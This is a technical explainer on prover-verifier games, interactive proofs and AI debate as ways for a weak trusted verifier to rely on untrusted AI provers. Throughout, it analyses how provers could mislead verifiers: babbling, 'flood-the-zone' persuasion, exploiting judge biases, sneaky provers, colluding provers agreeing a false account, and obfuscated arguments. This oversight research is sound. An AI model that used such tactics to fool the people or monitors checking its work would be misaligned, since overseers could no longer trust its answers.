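# Debating and cross-examined AI provers: when a verifier can trust their answers

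## Provers, verifiers and the meaning of justified trust

A prover-verifier game is a procedure for deciding questions with the help of AI systems that may lie. A weak but trusted party, the verifier, questions one or more capable but untrusted parties, the provers, and then gives a verdict. The provers' rewards depend at least partly on something other than whether that verdict is true. The designer must choose the questions and rewards so that the verifier can still rely on the answers it accepts.

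*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives an example from software. A strong model has written a program to a specification in ordinary English. A small model, which people trust but which could not have written the program, must decide whether the program meets the specification. Formal verification tools cannot help because translating the specification into a form they can process is impractical. The small model can question the strong one, which tries to get its program accepted. In Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment on this setup, GPT-4o was the prover, the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and half of the programs contained a planted bug. The median bug changed seven characters. In the sample printed in the paper, changing one constant in a comparison breaks the program.

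The verifier faces a decision problem, which is a yes-or-no question about any input in a large set X. The right answer is yes for the inputs in a subset S. In the example, X holds every pair of a specification and a program, and S holds the pairs in which the program does what the specification demands. The texts that the two models exchange are called messages. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol as fixing the number of rounds, the format of the messages and the order of speaking. Any guarantee also depends on how the verifier chooses its questions and reaches its verdict, so a claim that a protocol is reliable covers those rules too.

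### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can reject a correct program or accept an incorrect one. The completeness error is the highest chance, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects a claim its prover defends honestly. The soundness error is the highest chance, over all false claims and all prover strategies, that the verifier accepts. Completeness needs only one prover that can make the case for a correct program, but soundness has to hold against every prover, including ones much cleverer than the designer expected. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal in terms of recall and precision. Perfect recall means that some prover can get the verifier to accept every correct program, and perfect precision means that no prover can get it to accept an incorrect one.

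A protocol is valid if its completeness error (the probability of rejecting an honestly defended correct program) and its soundness error (the probability of accepting a buggy one) add up to less than 1. The threshold is 1 because a verifier that ignores the program and accepts with probability p has a completeness error of 1 − p and a soundness error of p, which sum to exactly 1 for any p. A sum below 1 therefore means that the verdict carries some information about the program. Equivalently, 1 − (completeness error) is greater than the soundness error, so the verifier is more likely to accept any honestly defended correct program than any buggy one, however well the prover argues.

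A verifier can widen even a small gap between the pass rates of correct and buggy programs by repeating the conversation. Suppose correct programs pass at least 60% of the time and buggy ones at most 50%. The verifier can run the whole conversation 1,000 times with fresh random choices and accept the program if more than 550 runs end in acceptance. The chance of rejecting a correct program and the chance of accepting a buggy one are then each below one in a thousand.

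Shu and colleagues use a textbook example with even simpler arithmetic. A prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same up to labels, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. One round has a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 1/2. If the prover must answer correctly in all of twenty rounds, the soundness error falls to about one in a million.

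When people check real arguments, an honest model sometimes answers badly and the checker sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse such reviews in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Each further check makes it more likely that a false claim is caught, but also that a true one is rejected. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct program passes each check with probability 0.95 and a buggy one with probability 0.5, that the checks are independent, and that one failure means rejection. After five checks, the verifier accepts about 3% of buggy programs (the soundness error) and rejects about 23% of correct ones (the completeness error). Ten checks cut the soundness error to about 0.1% but raise the completeness error to about 40%.

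Both errors can also grow together. A language model near the limit of its competence raises spurious objections to good arguments and overlooks real flaws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the accuracy gap between the answers the verifier accepted and those it rejected collapsed, so its verdicts were not far from coin tosses.

Completeness also depends on the prover, since even an honest prover must be able to carry out its side of the protocol. Shu and colleagues tested ten recent models as provers on 100 tasks with exact, automatic verifiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 of the tasks on average, including 21 of the 40 that required several rounds of interaction. In eight of those 40, it found the right method but still failed to convince the verifier.

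Neither error measures how often the prover is right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separate correctness from what they call checkability. A model may get many problems wrong and still be checkable if the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones. Justified trust in this sense applies to the accepted answer, even if the prover is dishonest.

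### Average error and worst-case error

Completeness and soundness errors are both maxima, whereas the accuracy figures that machine-learning researchers usually report are averages. A verifier might decide 990 of 1,000 programs correctly every time but always accept the other ten, which all contain the same kind of off-by-one error. Its average error is 1%, but its soundness error is 100%, so the protocol is invalid. Repeating the protocol does not help because the verifier makes the same mistake on every run.

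A 1% error may be tolerable if programs arrive at random. But if the prover writes the programs and is rewarded in training when they are accepted, training will favour off-by-one errors, and the average measured beforehand will be a poor guide to what happens. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about language models used as judges. These models agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour answers for their position, length or authorship, and a prover could exploit any of these biases.

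Hammond and Adam-Day express the two aims as two losses to minimise. The expected loss is the chance of a wrong verdict, averaged over the inputs the verifier is likely to receive. The worst-case loss is the highest chance of a wrong verdict on any input. Minimising the expected loss should produce a verifier that is probably right about an unseen program, even if a prover can fool it with some particular code. Minimising the worst-case loss aims at a verifier that is hard to fool with any code.

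Worst-case performance is clearly the better target for safety, but nobody can search through all programs and all lines of argument. Hammond and Adam-Day concede that optimising for it is intractable in very complex real-world settings. Their experiments approximate the worst case by having the verifier judge each test program ten times and counting the programs it gets wrong every time. This count can reveal a weak verifier, but it can't prove that a verifier is sound because it covers only some programs and arguments.

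### Strategies, losses and equilibria

What the provers do depends on what they stand to gain, so we can analyze their behavior with game theory. A strategy is a complete rule for play. A prover's strategy specifies what to write after every possible course of the conversation, and a verifier's strategy specifies what to ask and when to accept. If a player is a neural network, its weights determine its strategy.

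A loss is a number that a player tries to minimize, and a payoff is its negative. Anil and colleagues give the verifier a loss for wrong verdicts and the prover a loss whenever the verifier's verdict is not "yes", even if "yes" would be wrong. The two losses therefore favor the same verdict when the program is correct and opposite verdicts when it is buggy.

A toy version of the code example shows how such players can settle into stable strategies. Half of the programs are correct. The prover can send either checkable arguments, which succeed only for correct programs, or vague reassurance. The verifier can either check what it receives or reject everything unread.

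| | Prover sends checkable arguments | Prover sends vague reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | Verifier right 100%, programs accepted 50% | Verifier right 50%, programs accepted 0% |
| Verifier rejects unread | Verifier right 50%, programs accepted 0% | Verifier right 50%, programs accepted 0% |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players are doing. When the verifier checks arguments, the prover's best response is to send checkable ones, which raises acceptance from 0% to 50%. Anything the prover sends is a best response if the verifier rejects every argument without reading it.

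A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the other players do. Checking is dominant for the verifier in this table because the verifier would not do better in either column by rejecting without reading. If the effort of checking reduced the verifier's payoff even slightly, checking would no longer be dominant, because the verifier would do better to reject vague reassurance unread.

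In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The toy game has two such equilibria. In one, the prover sends checkable arguments and the verifier checks them. In the other, the prover sends vague reassurance and the verifier rejects it unread. The second is useless, with a completeness error of 1, but neither player can improve it alone. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

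In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating that a follower will respond in its own interest. If the verifier leads in the toy game, it commits to checking, because it will then be right 100% of the time instead of 50%. This rules out the useless outcome. It matters who leads, because Anil and colleagues proved that reaching an equilibrium of their game with the prover leading does not indicate that the protocol is reliable.

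In a zero-sum game, any gain to one player is an equal loss to the other. Two provers play such a game if one argues for accepting a program, the other argues for rejecting it, and the verdict gives the winner a point and takes one from the loser. The toy game is not zero-sum, because the prover and verifier both do well when a correct program passes.

Provers on the same side may use correlated strategies, meaning that they coordinate through a plan and random numbers agreed in advance. Suppose two provers defend a buggy sorting routine and the verifier questions them separately about the same loop. If they agreed on a false account beforehand, their answers match even though neither hears the other's conversation. But if only one of them receives a surprise question, the other cannot adjust its answers to it. Soundness with two provers has to hold against every such pair. It also requires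 that the provers cannot communicate during questioning, and *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) acknowledges that in practice the verifier cannot check this.

Trained networks rarely reach any of these equilibria exactly, so the theory often uses looser versions. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a stated tolerance by changing its strategy. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to a nearby strategy, such as one produced by small changes to a network's weights, though a very different strategy might do better.

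### From interactive proofs to trained networks

The prover and the verifier come from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class". The writer of a book has to answer in advance every question a reader might raise, while students in a class can interrupt the lecturer at the crucial points. In their model, the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has to work fast. The verifier need not trust the prover or know what it is, because it relies only on the randomness of its own coin tosses.

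*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a proposal for training AI. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and in theory it lets a judge settle much harder questions than checking a single answer would. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper describes whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, Irving and his colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

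Three years later Anil and colleagues used neural networks for both the prover and the verifier, and introduced the name "prover-verifier game". In one of their tasks the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The two networks developed this protocol in training, without anyone programming it.

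The approach depends on whether the equilibria of the game are the valid protocols. Training pushes each player towards a lower loss, so if play settles at all, it should settle near an equilibrium. If a valid protocol is not an equilibrium, some player can lower its loss by abandoning it, and training will tend to move away from it. Training can also settle on verdicts that deserve no trust if some equilibrium is not a valid protocol, as with the verifier that rejects everything unread. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the equilibria and the valid protocols match, up to a stated tolerance, for a game with one prover in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the losses track the worst case. Kim and Lee prove a match for a game in which the prover only rewrites another model's solution into a form that the verifier can check.

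## Why it matters that the verifier commits first

In one equilibrium of the previous section's toy game, the verifier rejects everything unread and the prover sends nothing worth reading. The game of Anil and colleagues has a similar equilibrium. The prover sends one message about a claim, such as "this program is correct", and the verifier gives a probability that the answer is yes. The players minimise these losses:

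- Verifier's loss = average of −log(probability the verifier gives to the true answer)
- Prover's loss = average of −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

With base-2 logarithms, a player loses nothing if the verifier gives that player's preferred answer a probability of 1, and loses 1 bit if the probability is 1/2. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose half of the programs are correct and the prover sends "looks fine" with all of them. The message carries no information, so the verifier should answer 1/2 every time, at a loss of 1 bit. If the verifier answers 1/2 whatever the prover sends, the prover has no reason to attach checkable proofs. Game theorists call this kind of Nash equilibrium a babbling equilibrium.

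### What commitment changes

Now suppose the verifier commits to its rule before the prover chooses a strategy. The verifier will answer "yes" with probability 0.99 if the message contains a valid proof, and with probability 0.01 otherwise. On a correct program, the prover sends a proof because doing so cuts its loss from 6.6 bits to 0.015. On a buggy program no proof exists, so the prover loses 6.6 bits whatever it sends. The verifier loses only 0.015 bits on every program, compared with 1 bit if it ignores messages. A verifier that moves first and foresees the prover's response will therefore use them.

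Under this rule, the prover's average loss is about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit when it babbles, so a prover that moves first has a reason to babble. Anil and colleagues prove this with a very small game. The input is 0 or 1, which is also the right answer. The prover can either report the input or always send the message "2". If it commits to reporting the input, the verifier will follow its reports and give "yes" zero probability when the input is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If it commits to "2", the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 1/2, and the prover loses 1 bit. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

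Complete babbling is the prover's best choice because of the logarithmic loss. Against a verifier that has to accept or reject, a prover that commits first can do better by mixing truth and falsehood. Suppose that 40% of programs are correct and the verifier accepts any program that is at least as likely to be correct as not. A prover that commits to silence gets nothing accepted, and one that commits to honest reports gets 40% accepted. But the prover can instead commit to reporting "pass" for every correct program and for two thirds of the buggy ones. A "pass" is then right exactly half the time, so the verifier accepts it, and 80% of programs get through. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse this order of play in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They show that a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can raise the average chance of conviction even when the judge is fully rational.

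The timing of the input matters too. If the verifier knows which program it will judge when it chooses its strategy, it can pick "always accept" for a correct program and "always reject" for a buggy one. Either strategy gets that program right without using the message, but doesn't help the verifier judge the next program. Anil and colleagues call this the "trivial verifier". They compared all eight possible orders, counting a protocol as reliable if it makes no errors of either kind.

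| Order of moves | Is every reliable protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a reliable protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, input | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, input, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players at once, input | Yes | No | Babbling |
| Prover, verifier, input | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, input, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Input, both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
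| Input, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Input, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Only the two orders in which the verifier moves first have no failure. Commitment helps by removing the bad equilibria. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium with the verifier leading is also a Nash equilibrium, so the verifier does not need commitment to keep to a good rule.

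Economists have found something similar in games with hard evidence, where a speaker can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, describe a speaker who knows five facts, each of which supports his claim with probability 1/2. The listener wants to accept the claim only if at least three facts support it, but the speaker can show only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, she errs in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, those with exactly two supporting facts. She does better if she puts facts 1 to 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires two supporting facts from the same group. Any three facts include such a pair, so she never rejects a claim she should accept, and she wrongly accepts in only four combinations.

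The listener also has no reason to drop this rule after hearing the speaker. A speaker who shows one fact from each group must have no better pair to show, so at most two facts support his case and the listener is right to reject it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener has no reason to drop any optimal rule in their model after hearing the speaker. *Evidence games* (2017) proves a related result, that under natural conditions a principal who rewards an agent based on the agent's evidence gets the same outcome by committing to a reward policy in advance as by choosing the reward afterwards.

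These results assume that speakers care only about their reward. Osun and Ozbay tested the prediction in *Evidence Games* and found that commitment did change the outcome, making evaluations more accurate. They attribute this to an aversion to lying. Some people disclose evidence against themselves even if it lowers their reward, and an evaluator who can commit in advance can design the rewards with this in mind.

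### The theorem for deterministic verifiers

Anil and colleagues' positive result relies on the strong assumption that the verifier's options include a deterministic rule with zero completeness error and zero soundness error. Given such a rule, if the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does and before the input is given, a pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is a reliable protocol.

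A reliable protocol is an equilibrium because the verifier's loss is already zero and the prover cannot do better either, since the verifier accepts every true claim and no message would get a false one accepted. Conversely, suppose the verifier puts some weight on a rule that fails on some input. Its loss is then above zero, and it could reach zero by switching to the error-free rule, since the prover would respond with valid proofs. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

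The argument that the prover will respond with valid proofs can fail if the verifier makes no errors. Such a verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero on false claims, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does on the true ones, and it has no incentive to prove them. The argument works if the prover chooses its response separately for each input, or if the verifier is always slightly less than certain, as with the 0.99 rule above.

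Later work extends the theorem to games with a second, dishonest role. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a helpful prover writes correct solutions and a sneaky prover writes incorrect ones meant to fool the verifier. The sneaky prover secures soundness because, if the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover will find and send it, and the verifier's loss will rise above zero. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) works out a simplified case in which a model answers questions using material from a helpful and a sneaky search model. The answering model commits first to a threshold for accepting material, and the threshold it chooses in equilibrium depends heavily on the sneaky searcher.

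Kim and Lee prove their version by a similar argument, which also needs a verifier that can reach zero loss. They therefore assume that a perfect classifier exists, meaning a verifier that can tell right solutions from wrong ones however they are written, and such a verifier has little need of a prover. Anil and colleagues' theorem assumes less, because its error-free rule may reject a true claim that comes with a bad proof.

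Even the weaker assumption leaves out many useful protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that any problem that has a valid protocol with zero soundness error is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast verifier can check unaided. A valid protocol with a deterministic verifier always has zero soundness error, so any problem it solves is also in NP. The theorem does not cover the graph test in the previous section, which relies on a secret random choice and always leaves some soundness error.

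### A valid protocol that the prover abandons

Once the verifier may randomise and make some errors, a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day show this using a game with four inputs, 0 to 3. The right answer is yes for odd inputs and no for even ones. The prover has three strategies. It can send 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones; send 0, 1, 2 and 1 for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3; or send the input itself.

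With probability 5/8, the verifier follows a rule that accepts messages 1 and 2. Otherwise, it follows a rule that accepts messages 0 and 1. It therefore always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts message 3.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | no | yes | no | yes |
| Message if the prover reports odd or even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
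| Chance of acceptance | 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1 |
| Message if the prover sends 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of acceptance | 3/8 | 1 | 5/8 | 1 |

A prover that reports odd or even gets every true claim accepted, so the completeness error is 0. None of the three strategies gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, so the soundness error is 5/8. The two errors add up to less than 1, so the protocol is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover can gain by sending 2 instead of 0 on input 2. This raises its chance of acceptance there from 3/8 to 5/8 and changes nothing else. If the four inputs are equally likely, the switch lowers its loss from about 0.71 bits to 0.52.

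The example is artificial, because the soundness error is 5/8 only if the prover is limited to the game's three strategies. A prover that could send 1 on every input would fool this verifier every time. The prover's switch stays within the 5/8 bound, so the verifier's guarantee still holds, but the match between valid protocols and equilibria fails. The prover has nothing to gain on false claims if the soundness error is zero, but with any larger error it can look for the false claims and messages that succeed most often, and training will push it to do so.

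### When average error favours an invalid protocol

The match can also fail in the other direction, because a verifier that minimises its average error may choose an invalid protocol. Suppose that 90% of claims are true and the verifier can choose between two rules. The first rejects each true claim with probability 0.4, even when the prover defends it honestly, and accepts each false claim with probability 0.5 if the prover argues as well as it can. The second accepts every claim.

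| | Completeness error | Soundness error | Sum | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning rule | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 (valid) | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 1 | 1 (invalid) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |

Accepting everything gives the verifier a lower loss than the questioning rule does, even though its verdicts then carry no information, so moving first does not help. With these error rates, the questioning rule beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything only if the share of true claims is between 5/11 and 5/9, or roughly 45% to 56%.

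This cannot happen under Anil and colleagues' assumption. If an error-free rule is available, its average error is zero, and any rule with zero average error is right on every input that ever occurs. But when even the best available rule makes mistakes, as any neural verifier will, minimizing average error does not necessarily minimize worst-case error.

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener also minimises average error, and the grouping rule errs in only 4 of 32 cases. Yet its soundness error is 1, because the speaker always succeeds in those four cases. No rule that relies on two facts chosen by the speaker can be valid here, because whatever pair a deserving speaker shows, some undeserving speaker could show the same pair.

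The listener can get a valid protocol by asking questions. The speaker names three supporting facts, and the listener demands proof of two of them, chosen at random. A speaker with three supporting facts always passes. A speaker with only two has to include a false one and passes only if the listener doesn't ask about it. This happens with probability 1/3, which is also the total error. Glazer and Rubinstein note that in an earlier model of theirs, where the listener could choose which evidence to request, the listener also used randomisation to verify the speaker's claims. The listener has to commit to the method of choosing the questions but keep the questions secret until the speaker has named the facts.

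### Losses that track the worst case

Hammond and Adam-Day's "nip" game (short for neural interactive proof) allows a conversation of several rounds, so the verifier can ask questions of this kind. It also replaces the average losses with worst-case ones. Write c for the highest chance of a wrong verdict on any true claim, and s for the highest chance on any false claim. The losses are:

- Prover's loss = c − s
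- Verifier's loss = c + s

The prover's goal is to have every claim accepted, so it gains when c falls and when s rises. The verifier's goal is to keep both low. The proportion of claims that are true no longer matters. In the example above, the verifier's loss is 0.9 with the questioning rule and 1 if it accepts everything, so the valid protocol is now the better choice for it.

Their Theorem 8 states that, if a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading. The exact case shows why one might expect this. A prover that responds as well as possible makes c as low and s as high as the verifier's rule allows. The verifier's loss is then the sum of its completeness and soundness errors, so a verifier that moves first chooses the rule that minimizes this sum. The minimum is below 1 if any valid protocol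 exists.

The word "approximate" is needed because many valid protocols are not the best one. If the best protocol has a total error of 0.2, one with a total error of 0.6 is also valid, but the verifier could improve on it. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore give each player a tolerance. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the smallest total error of any valid protocol, which is 0.8 in this case. The verifier's tolerance is 1 minus the smallest loss it can guarantee when the prover may choose any response within the prover's own tolerance.

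To show that a valid protocol is an approximate equilibrium, Hammond and Adam-Day suppose the opposite, namely that the prover could lower its loss by at least its tolerance t. Let c′ and s′ be the errors after it switches. The proof then takes four steps:

1. By assumption, c − s ≥ c′ − s′ + t.
2. The soundness error s covers every prover strategy, including the new one, so s ≥ s′.
3. Adding 2s on the left and 2s′ on the right gives c + s ≥ c′ + s′ + t.
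4. The sum c′ + s′ is at least the smallest total error, and t is 1 minus that smallest total, so c + s ≥ 1.

This contradicts the protocol's validity. Step 2 works only if s is the bound over all provers, but the loss in the game measures the error against the prover actually playing. The written proof also covers only the prover's side in this direction.

For the converse, they start from an approximate equilibrium. They take the prover's responses within its tolerance, keep those that fool the verifier most often on false claims, and choose from these the one that best defends true claims. If the total error with this response were 1 or more, the verifier could lower its loss by at least its own tolerance by switching to its safest rule. This would contradict the approximate equilibrium, so the total error must be below 1.

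"Approximate" therefore means only that the total error is below 1. A protocol with a total error of 0.95 qualifies even if one with 0.2 is available. In the game with inputs 0 to 3, the smallest total error is 1/2, which the verifier gets by mixing its two rules evenly, so the prover's tolerance is 1/2. The prover can lower its nip loss from −3/8 to −5/8 by switching strategies, but that gain of 1/4 is within the tolerance, so the valid protocol now counts as an approximate equilibrium.

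In their analysis, Zhang and colleagues require soundness against every prover but measure how well a model convinces the verifier as an average over a distribution of inputs.

### Finding the hard inputs

The nip losses depend on the hardest true claim and the hardest false claim, which nobody knows in advance. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim and gains when the verifier gets them wrong. The other players' losses then depend on the errors on these two claims. According to Proposition 10, the approximate equilibria stay the same, provided the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. This is because an adversary that responds perfectly picks the claims with the highest error, so the new losses equal the worst-case ones.

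The adversary must be able to produce any possible input, and its choice must be exactly optimal. If it overlooks the hardest buggy program, the verifier will appear safer than it is. Someone also has to know which of the chosen claims is true. That is easy if the adversary plants a bug in a program known to be correct, but much harder for programs that nobody can check.

The alternative is to train on average error and hope that the worst case follows. Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which it does:

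- With enough examples, the worst error on the training examples is close to the worst error on all inputs, for every strategy the players might use.
- The strategy with the lowest average error on the examples has a worst error there that exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most an amount ρ, apart from a margin that shrinks with more data.

If both conditions hold, then with high probability the worst-case error of the strategy trained on averages exceeds the best possible by little more than ρ. The proof adds the gap between the examples and all inputs, which the first condition keeps small, to the gap between the two ways of training, which the second condition bounds.

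Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a type of problem that meets both conditions. The chance of error must change only gradually between similar inputs, and the examples must be able to come from every region of the input space. Inputs that are nearly as bad as the worst must also be reasonably common. If W is the worst-case error of the trained strategy, and inputs with an error within τ of the worst case always have a total probability of at least φ, then ρ is at most (1 − φ)W + φτ. Suppose that W is 0.4 and that 90% of inputs have an error within 0.1 of it. Then ρ is at most 0.13. The verifier from the previous section always accepts ten off-by-one programs in 1,000, so it has W = 1 and φ of at most 0.01. The formula then gives a bound of at least 0.99, which is almost no guarantee.

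Computer code also fits poorly with the requirement of gradual change. Changing one constant can turn a correct program into a buggy one, and if the verifier misses the change, its chance of being right falls from 100% to zero.

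## Provers that argue for opposite answers

A single character can decide whether a program is correct, and a weak verifier may never look at it. A second prover that gains when the verifier rejects the program has a reason to point that character out. Irving and colleagues built the debate game on this idea. Two provers, called debaters, each state an answer and then take turns making statements. The verifier, called the judge, picks a winner, and the winner's answer becomes the verdict.

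Hammond and Adam-Day write the players' losses as follows:

- Debater 1's loss = −(probability that the judge picks debater 1)
- Debater 2's loss = −(probability that the judge picks debater 2)
- Judge's loss = −(probability that the winner's answer is right)

The judge always picks one of the two debaters, so their game is zero-sum. A finite zero-sum game has a value, which is the average payoff a player can secure however well its opponent plays. Every Nash equilibrium gives the players that payoff. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses this fact to work out which answers the debaters should give before they start arguing.

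### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Suppose the question is whether some buffer size lets a program handle every input without crashing. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Alice names a buffer size, Bob names an input, and the judge runs the program once. With two sizes and two inputs, the game has four possible endings:

| | Bob names a short input | Bob names a long input |
|---|---|---|
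| Alice names a small buffer | Program runs | Program crashes |
| Alice names a large buffer | Program runs | Program runs |

If Alice names the small buffer, Bob wins with the long input, but he has no winning reply if she names the large one. Alice therefore wins under optimal play, and the right answer is yes. If the program also crashed on the long input with the large buffer, Bob could beat either choice, and the right answer would be no. In either case, the judge runs the program only once.

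Alice can force a win exactly when some single buffer size lets the program run on every input. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x is Alice's move, y is Bob's, and H is the judge's check. In a longer debate, Alice needs a move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further move, and so on until she wins. With 20 turns and two options at each, the debate can end in over a million ways, but the judge checks only the one that was played.

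Working backwards from the endings shows who should win. On Alice's turn, she is winning if at least one of her options leads to a position where she is winning. On Bob's turn, she is winning only if all of his options lead to such a position. The answer is yes if Alice is winning at the start.

Each extra turn lets the judge decide harder questions. With no debaters, a judge who works in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can decide the problems in the class P. With one debater who sends one message, the judge can decide those in NP. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. Irving and colleagues' proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem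 can be written as "there is a move such that for every reply...", with polynomially many moves and an ending that is easy to check.

Their example of counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a long computation. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The right answer is 6, but Alice says 7. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

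| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, 2 from 13 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, 1 from 15 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is not prime. If the range went up to 2^100, the debate would take 100 rounds. An honest Alice wins because she never states a false count for Bob to attack. Debaters can settle a dispute about a long deterministic computation the same way, with Alice stating the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point.

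*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's work further. It shows that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only a logarithmic number of steps.

A single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any answer in PSPACE, as in Hammond and Adam-Day's "nip" game. But the standard proof involves rewriting the whole question, including the verifier's check, as polynomials and testing them at random points, and nobody can rewrite a person's judgement as a polynomial. The proof for debate doesn't require this rewriting, because the judge only has to assess one ending.

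The theorem assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy for the right answer even if one exists. In the prime example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, which may take him as long as counting the primes himself. The proposal therefore depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The premise holds in the prime game if Bob can count, because if Alice's total is false, she must also give a false count for one of the halves. It fails for obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that Bob cannot feasibly find the flawed one.

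### Why rivalry alone conveys nothing

Irving and colleagues say that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never revealed. The same is true of any question on which the judge cannot check anything.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right. Alice has to argue for yes and Bob for no, and both know the answer. Each of them has the same finite set of messages available whichever answer is true. The judge follows some rule that gives, for every possible exchange, the probability of a yes verdict. The judge is then right exactly half the time:

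1. Alice's payoff is the probability of a yes verdict and Bob's is the probability of a no verdict. Both depend only on the messages.
2. The debaters therefore play the same game whichever answer is true, with the same moves and the same payoffs.
3. This game has a single value v, so in any equilibrium the judge says yes with probability v, whichever answer is true.
4. The judge is right with probability v if the answer is yes and 1 − v if it is no. The average is ½v + ½(1 − v) = ½.

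In every equilibrium, the judge rejects a true yes with probability 1 − v and accepts a false one with probability v. These error probabilities add up to 1, as they do for a verifier that ignores what it reads. More rounds, cleverer debaters or a better rule for the judge would not change this. If one answer is more likely at the outset, the judge can't do better than always choosing it.

The proof works only if the debaters are on opposite sides. If both may give the same answer and the judge picks the winner by tossing a coin, each wins half the time whatever it says. It is then an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but also for both to tell the same lie.

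Both debaters also need to know the answer. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins match, and Alice has seen only one coin and Bob only the other. The judge says yes if their reports match. If Bob is honest, Alice's report will match his half the time whatever she says, so she gains nothing by lying, and the same is true for Bob. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium in which the judge is always right, but it is fragile because neither debater gains anything by being honest.

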